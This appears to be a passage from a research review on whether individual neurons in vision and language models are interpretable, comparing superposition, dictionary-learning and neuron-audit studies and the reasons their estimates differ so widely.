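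A perfect dictionary would not be enough to understand a model's computation either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that features in one layer affect features in the next through the running state, where directions overlap. In the triangle, a feature that writes along d₁ would have a connection of −0.5 to one that reads along d₂, even if the two were unrelated. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many such connections join features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

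One response is to split up the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called VPD, described in Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters*. VPD searches for simple pieces of the weights that each carry out a small part of what the model has learned, so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input.

### Directions in brain recordings

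The same step from units to directions is possible with recordings from a brain. The combinations of cells that Klindt and colleagues found in 2023 came from a simpler method than an autoencoder. They grouped the activity patterns with K-means, a standard clustering method, and treated the center of each group as a direction u. Their score for how alike a direction's top pictures look is an interpretability index:

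index(u) = average similarity between the five images x with the highest u·f(x)

where f(x) is the list of responses to image x. They measured similarity with an image network that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgments. The same formula works for single cells.

They applied this to three sets of recordings:

| Recording | Units | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior temporal cortex of monkeys | 449 recording sites | 447 faces and 932 other objects |
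| A face patch in monkeys | 159 cells | 2,100 human and monkey faces |
| Brain scans of eight people | Small blocks of tissue | 9,000–10,000 photographs per person |

In all three, directions did better than single units on an automated version of the two-choice test, in which a similarity measure replaced the human participant. In the inferior temporal cortex, some directions picked out faces, round objects or the keys of a keyboard. The brain scans have to be interpreted differently from the other two, because each block of tissue contains many neurons, so the signal from a single block is already a mixture.

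Klindt and colleagues also tried adding pairs of units together. In both sets of monkey recordings, as in an image network, the units that were hardest to interpret alone could gain the most interpretability from pairing, and the clearest units could gain the least. This would be expected if some cells, but not others, are already close to an interpretable direction.

Higgins and colleagues, who recorded the 159 face-patch cells, reported in 2021 that individual cells lined up with separate, meaningful properties of faces. To test this, they trained 400 networks to describe faces with a short list of independent numbers. Klindt and colleagues later found that their directions matched those numbers even better than the cells did.

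However, the comparison favors directions from the start. K-means places each direction at the center of a group of images that already have similar activity, but a cell's axis may not pass near such a group. The top images for a direction may look alike for that reason alone. Consistent with this, Klindt and colleagues found the same gap in untrained image networks, so the gap can't be evidence that a network, or a brain, has learned to store features in superposition.

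The directions also carried over between people and between scanning sessions better than single blocks of tissue did. This could mean that directions are closer to what brains have in common, or it could be because combining many measurements tends to cancel out noise.

In an image network, K-means scored higher on the index (−0.0159) than the best sparse autoencoder (−0.0188). Higher scores are better, and the units are arbitrary.

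Another study in the 2025 review by Klindt and colleagues suggests that word vectors can be easier to interpret without being better at predicting brain activity. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues compared sparse word vectors with ordinary ones. People picked out the intruding word 92% of the time with the sparse vectors and 46% with the ordinary ones, but the two kinds predicted brain scans about equally well.

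Freeman and colleagues (2025) added a sparse autoencoder to a transformer they had trained to infer what a mouse was seeing from calcium imaging of its visual cortex. Some of the autoencoder's units responded to particular orientations, and ablating the units tied to a variable made the transformer worse at handling that variable. The ablations show which features the transformer uses to decode the recordings, but not whether the mouse's brain uses the same features, since the brain never receives the transformer's output.

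### Rereading the cat and car unit

Nick Cammarata worked on the 2020 study of InceptionV1 and believed its conclusion for years. In October 2026, he argued that its main examples were mistakes. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat and car unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

If so, the unit marks a real property, like Földiák's unit for "striped", and the network tells cats from cars by combining it with other units. Unlike a mixed unit, a detector for V shapes should respond to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars, and should stop responding to a cat when an experimenter hides the V. A V alone doesn't easily explain the whiskers and furry legs in the original synthesized images, though a unit could respond mainly to a shape and also to textures that often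 come with it.

Cammarata also reexamines the circuit in which a car signal seemed to spread into dog units. Superposition requires later units to recover the car signal, as the weighted sums do in the triangle, but he reports that no later unit uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the required form. The missing step matters more than the V shape, because this circuit was the evidence that the network stored one thing among unrelated others and then used it.

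Cammarata's most impressive evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no units that were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data but added later improvements to the architecture, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's units were then easy to interpret. If the original units had been mixed because the network had too few of them for the features in its data, the retrained network's units should have been mixed too.

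He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Units in the small versions covered broader categories, so that one unit responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had several more specific units. A shortage of units should instead have made each unit respond to more unrelated things.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a unit gradually extends from one thing to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. But people can find a connection between almost any two things once they know both, including two celebrities that excite the same cell. Watching the neuron during training is a good safeguard against inventing a connection,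 because each step has to appear in the right order.

A layer with readable units can also have features along other directions. In InceptionV1's early layers, where many units are easy to interpret, sparse autoencoders have found extra curve detectors for orientations that the units cover poorly.

Other researchers were less convinced. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His objection is about whole models and could be true even if every unit had a clear label.

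A small test from May 2026 favors dictionaries. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed sampling many images for each unit instead of optimizing one, took 100 random neurons and 100 random dictionary features from Meta's image model DINOv3. They generated four images for each and asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 1 to 4 how clear the common theme was.

| | Average rating | Rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
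| Dictionary features | 2.90 | 74% |

The difference is large, but Zhou and colleagues call the test a pilot, and only one AI model did the rating. Images generated to excite a unit also tend to show only what it responds to at its highest activations. One of their dictionary features had the same problem as CLIP's East Africa unit. At lower activations, the images mostly showed green surfaces with lines like a tennis court's, and at high activations they showed a tennis ball.

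This result doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, since he retrained one network to see whether its units could be clear, while Zhou and colleagues studied a different network without retraining it. Together, the two results suggest that the share of readable units depends heavily on the architecture. That makes it harder to treat superposition as a general law or to hope that every model can be understood without dictionaries.

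### The running state and the neurons

The superposition hypothesis may hold for one part of a transformer but not another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running state but not among the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity.

The first half is plausible in Llama 3.1 8B, where all 458,752 MLP neurons write to a running state with 4,096 entries, or 112 neurons per entry. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so if many of the neurons carry separate information, the directions have to overlap. There is much less need for individual neurons to mix information.

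Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* also casts doubt on what would have been a clear example of computation in superposition, a toy model that appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. The paper traces the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training task, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Elhage and colleagues did find that small networks can perform some kinds of computation in superposition, so the dispute is over whether real models do it much.

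Linsefors's last reason comes from VPD, which she co-authored. It found fewer active pieces than neurons in a language model's MLPs, whereas heavy superposition should produce more pieces than neurons. The count is only as reliable as the method, which would undercount if it merged two computations into one piece.

The mixtures don't seem to be random. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for seemingly unrelated features that interfere with each other in two small language models. Interventions based on the patterns that the two models shared also changed the behavior of much larger models, including one with 70 billion weights. If each network had packed its features arbitrarily, the patterns should have differed. But the shared patterns matched human intuition only weakly, so they don't look much like the sensible offshoots that Cammarata describes.

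If Linsefors is right, something else must explain a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues had already found one possibility when they tried to prevent superposition. They trained models in which very few neurons, sometimes only one, could be active at once, and the neurons were still mixed.

They explain this with a model with one neuron, which is either on or off. Each input has one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature has a different correct next token. The usual training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

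- If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain about A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
- If it responds to A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training therefore favors the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition. A dictionary couldn't split this neuron into A and B, because the neuron's activation is the same for both and no other neuron in the model distinguishes them. In a larger layer, a dictionary can separate two things that excite the same neuron only if the rest of the layer responds to them differently.

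## How many language-model neurons have one job

Estimates of the share of language-model neurons that are easy to interpret range from under 2% to about 90%. Since the lowest estimates, the models have changed, and researchers have changed which activations they examine and their criteria for counting a neuron as understood.

### Early counts

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons more readable by changing the activation function. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete. If zᵢ is the weighted sum for neuron i, its activation is

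aᵢ = zᵢ × e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

In a layer of four neurons, the sums 4, 0, 0, 0 give activations of 3.8, 0, 0, 0, while the sums 1, 1, 1, 1 give 0.25 each. The layer therefore preserves much more of a signal concentrated in one neuron than of one spread over four.

Raters looked at the passages that activated each neuron most and judged whether the neuron was interpretable at first glance. They found 35% of neurons interpretable in ordinary models and 60% in models with SoLU. SoLU made the models worse at predicting text until the researchers added a step that rescales the layer's activations. The researchers came to suspect that this step helped partly by amplifying weak activations, which would let a model keep spreading features over many neurons. The raters would have missed this spreading because they saw only the strongest activations.

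Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the judging in 2023. They used GPT-4 to study all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, in three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 sees passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 sees only the description and predicts the activation on each token of some passages.
3. Score: the researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

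Cammarata, who started the project, says that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. To pass, a neuron's activations on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages had to have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the activations GPT-4 predicted from the neuron's description. At that level, the description accounts for about half of the variation. On random passages alone, only about 0.2% of neurons passed. A neuron can fail because it responds to unrelated things, or because GPT-4 wrote a bad description or couldn't apply a good one.

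The low figure matched the prevailing view at the time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), a dictionary-learning study of a one-layer model, concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

Automatic descriptions soon improved. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for human-written descriptions of a sample of the neurons, so the describing model was no longer the obvious limit on quality. But a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation, so even good descriptions left out a lot. The descriptions also covered only when a neuron activates. This set includes the description of the "John" neuron that never mentions John.

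### Circuits made of neurons

Even if every neuron were readable, nobody could follow a behavior that depended on most of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a behavior needs and whether it needs fewer dictionary features. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs.

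A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for the behavior. Arora and colleagues tested each candidate circuit by fixing units at their average activations. Suppose the preference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every unit fixed:

- Faithfulness: Fix everything outside the circuit. If the preference is still 3.6, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.
- Completeness: Fix only the circuit. If the preference drops to 0.2, completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05.

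A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both, counting the same neuron at different token positions separately. Circuits of dictionary features were no sparser.

Two choices had made neurons look worse in earlier comparisons. First, researchers had often used the entries of the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the running state, instead of the neurons' activations. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, researchers had mostly picked units with Integrated Gradients, which estimates a unit's effect by averaging gradients at several points between two versions of a sentence. This method is slow and gives noisy results in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier for a given sentence and takes only one backward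 pass. They ran the final tests on the original model, so errors in this approximation could not have made the circuits look better than they were.

The 200 neurons are enough to choose between a singular and a plural verb, a much narrower task than predicting the word. The other neurons were fixed at their averages over sentences built on the same templates, so they could still supply what those sentences have in common, such as the need for a verb. The result also doesn't show that each of the 200 has one job, because a small circuit could consist of neurons that each have several. Another of their tests comes closer to showing specialized neurons. When the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as mapping the city to the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

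### Nine poles in ten

In October 2026, Cammarata reported on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He and his colleagues at Goodfire estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. That figure is far higher than the one he helped produce in 2023. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

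The share with one job is higher when counting poles than when counting neurons. A neuron that responds to sailing at one pole and tax law at the other counts as two poles with one job each, although an older study might have called it polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one job, between 80% and 90% of neurons have one job at *each* pole, and many of those may have two jobs in total. Treating the poles separately is still reasonable in a gated model, where unrelated inputs can drive the two poles.

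The figure also depends on how weak an activation the auditor considers. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things like these. In small samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. An auditor must also decide whether, say, an idiom and its translation count as one thing.

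The audit's software also made mistakes. It listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but the neuron was often responding where the next word would be "boat". The software missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata reports that apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be related on closer inspection. But rechecking only the failures can raise the pass rate and never lower it. A stricter audit would examine the poles that passed just as closely. It would also include unlabeled sets of texts from several poles, to measure how often an auditor finds a connection that isn't there.

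Cammarata treats the 90% figure as a rough guide and kept it because early reviewers felt lost without a number. He thinks it is more important to learn *why* things share a neuron. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he also acknowledges that researchers don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

The same report says that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) says that Nanda disputes the claim that most neurons are readable. These are different objections, since someone could accept the 90% figure and still doubt that it changes much.

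### Describing a neuron well enough to predict it

In the companion paper from November, Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions more directly. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models replace each large MLP with many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. This model also has one "shared" expert that runs on every token.

In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations and raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, it would have risen to 2.058, and the model would have given the correct token about 6% less probability on a typical prediction. That change is small but not trivial. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, in which loss is proportional to training compute to the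 power of −0.05, a model trained with a little over half the compute would show the same rise. The loss is also an average, so a small rise can hide severe damage to a rare skill.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions of neurons are also most precise in these two ranges, which together cover 6% of a neuron's activations. This is a reason to concentrate on strong activations when describing a neuron.

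To count a neuron's jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped the cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. Under this criterion, two very different texts can count as the same job if the model processes them in the same way. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

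AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text, but random text makes the test easy. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "U.S. states" would do almost as well as "Colorado", because random passages rarely mention any state. Passages about Utah would distinguish the two descriptions.

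The description might also do badly at finding the right passages in ordinary text, where strong activations can be rare. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest, only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out would strongly activate the neuron.

Simulation is a harder test. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers ablate the neuron, which makes the language model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated activations in its place. These undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If 80% of the total damage could be undone, for instance, the simulation would have undone 58% of the total. Unlike the correlation that Bills and colleagues used in 2023, this score gives most weight to activations that the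 rest of the model relies on, so a description could do well here and badly on their test.

The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These texts are good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives a neuron's highest activations but, like the images that researchers synthesize for vision networks, they are weak evidence about its lower activations.

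Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are easier to understand than people thought. The essay and the companion paper aren't independent of each other, since Cammarata is an author of both. But Goodfire has published an atlas of the neurons, which lets outsiders look for counterexamples, and researchers elsewhere have reached some related conclusions.

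### What a neuron adds

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so each pole always pushes the model in the same direction. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined whether that push contains two unrelated concepts at once. It did in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

A neuron can be among the 99% and still respond to more than one thing. The "John" neuron responds to both password cracking and the Gospels, and it passes because it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron fails if it responds to two unrelated things and, whenever it responds to either, adds something for both. The single neuron in Bricken's example has to do this because it has only one output, which must make the correct next tokens for both A and B more likely. Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that such mixing is rare in much larger models.

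They also moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes neurons more practical to study, because researchers can read outputs in much the same way across most layers and more easily compare neurons in different layers.

### A smaller share but a larger number

All the sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many of the strongest activations each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

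In the four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed many more of them.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
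| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This makes it hard to explain a prediction by reading neurons one at a time. Reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons, at five seconds each, would take about 400 hours for a single token. The result is consistent with Arora's circuits of 200 neurons, because keeping nearly all of a model's predictive ability takes far more neurons than choosing between "have" and "has".

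These numbers may overstate how many neurons a model needs. Ranking neurons by activation ignores the length of their output vectors, so it can keep a neuron that adds very little and drop one that adds more. A larger model also usually starts with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase (0.058 for a loss of 2, compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3). This stricter limit could explain part of the increase with model size.

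The study also corrects Goodfire's figure of 7.8%, which Tigges and colleagues reported as the share of expert neurons they kept. That figure excluded the shared expert, which they left untouched. With its 512 neurons per layer included, the model kept 832 of 4,608, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. By this measure the model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

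Dense models pose a further difficulty for descriptions based on strong activations. If Gemma 3's largest model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens. The top and bottom 3% of its activations can cover at most 6% of tokens, so at least 72% of the activations kept would fall outside the range that Tigges and colleagues found easiest to describe. Many of those activations may contribute little, for the reasons above, but a range chosen for one mixture-of-experts model may still not work for a dense one.

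Routing may also make neurons in experts look more selective. inneratom-ai found that these neurons' strongest activations fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but only when the count is limited to tokens that reach the neuron's own expert. Sorting tokens by K-means clustering, without using the router's choices, made neurons look almost as selective in two of the models with experts. Much of their apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first.

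The selectivity still matters for understanding the running model, since a neuron in an expert never receives the tokens that the router sends elsewhere. But a dense model has no router, so its neurons may look less selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used. Routing in that model depends much less on which token arrives, so the effect could be smaller.

### Which texts

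The neurons' descriptions may also hold only for the kinds of text that researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that researchers want interpretability mainly to anticipate unexpected behavior, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post asks for tests on several unusual kinds:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
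- strings of random words
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and the documents that companies use to shape a model's character
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards

It also suggests that an explanation based on neurons should at least predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. A neuron description such as "responds to requests for bomb-making instructions" adds little if the prompt openly asks for them, but it could add a lot if the request is in a cipher.

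The post has no experiments, so it doesn't show that descriptions fail on such texts. But the BERT study found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change completely from one source of text to another. A corpus of 10 billion tokens should be varied enough to avoid the crudest version of that problem. Jailbreaks would be a tiny part of any ordinary corpus, though, so a description could be wrong about every one of them and still score 95%.

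### The counts side by side

| Study | Result | Model | Activations examined | What counts as success | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU (2022) | 35%, or 60% with SoLU | Anthropic's own models | Strongest | Interpretable at first glance | People |
| Bills and colleagues (2023) | 1.7% of neurons | GPT-2 XL | Strong and random | A description predicts about half the variation | GPT-4 |
| Cammarata | About 90% of poles | Qwen3-32B | No single cutoff | One main job, possibly with related offshoots | Researchers, with software |
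| Tigges and colleagues | Most neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mainly the top and bottom 3% | One mode, or one that dominates | Circuit analysis |
| Shone and Dunlap | About 99% of cases or more | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for the "John" neuron | A sample of cases | No two unrelated concepts added at once | Readouts of outputs, and ablation |

Much of the gap between 1.7% and 90% comes from differences between the tests. The *Titanic* neuron could have one main job and still fail the 2023 test if its description doesn't predict how strongly it responds to each mention of a ship. SoLU's baseline of 35%, from a year earlier, was about 20 times the OpenAI figure because recognizing a theme in the strongest examples is much easier than predicting activations token by token. Running the 2023 procedure on Qwen3-32B, with a current model in place of GPT-4, would help show how much of the remaining gap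 comes from the neurons.

Researchers disagree about what counts as related. Cammarata regards most of what shares a pole as sensible offshoots of one job, but a skeptic could regard some of those offshoots as separate jobs that an auditor has convinced himself are related. Better instruments won't settle this unless the two sides first agree on a test, such as whether raters who don't know the neuron can tell its offshoots from another neuron's.

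The results also differ on how much weak activations matter. Goodfire's results support ignoring most of them in one model, while the dense models in the inneratom-ai study need many more. Despite its title, that study measured how many activations models need and how selective the neurons in experts are, but not how many jobs a neuron has. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure directly in a labeling study.
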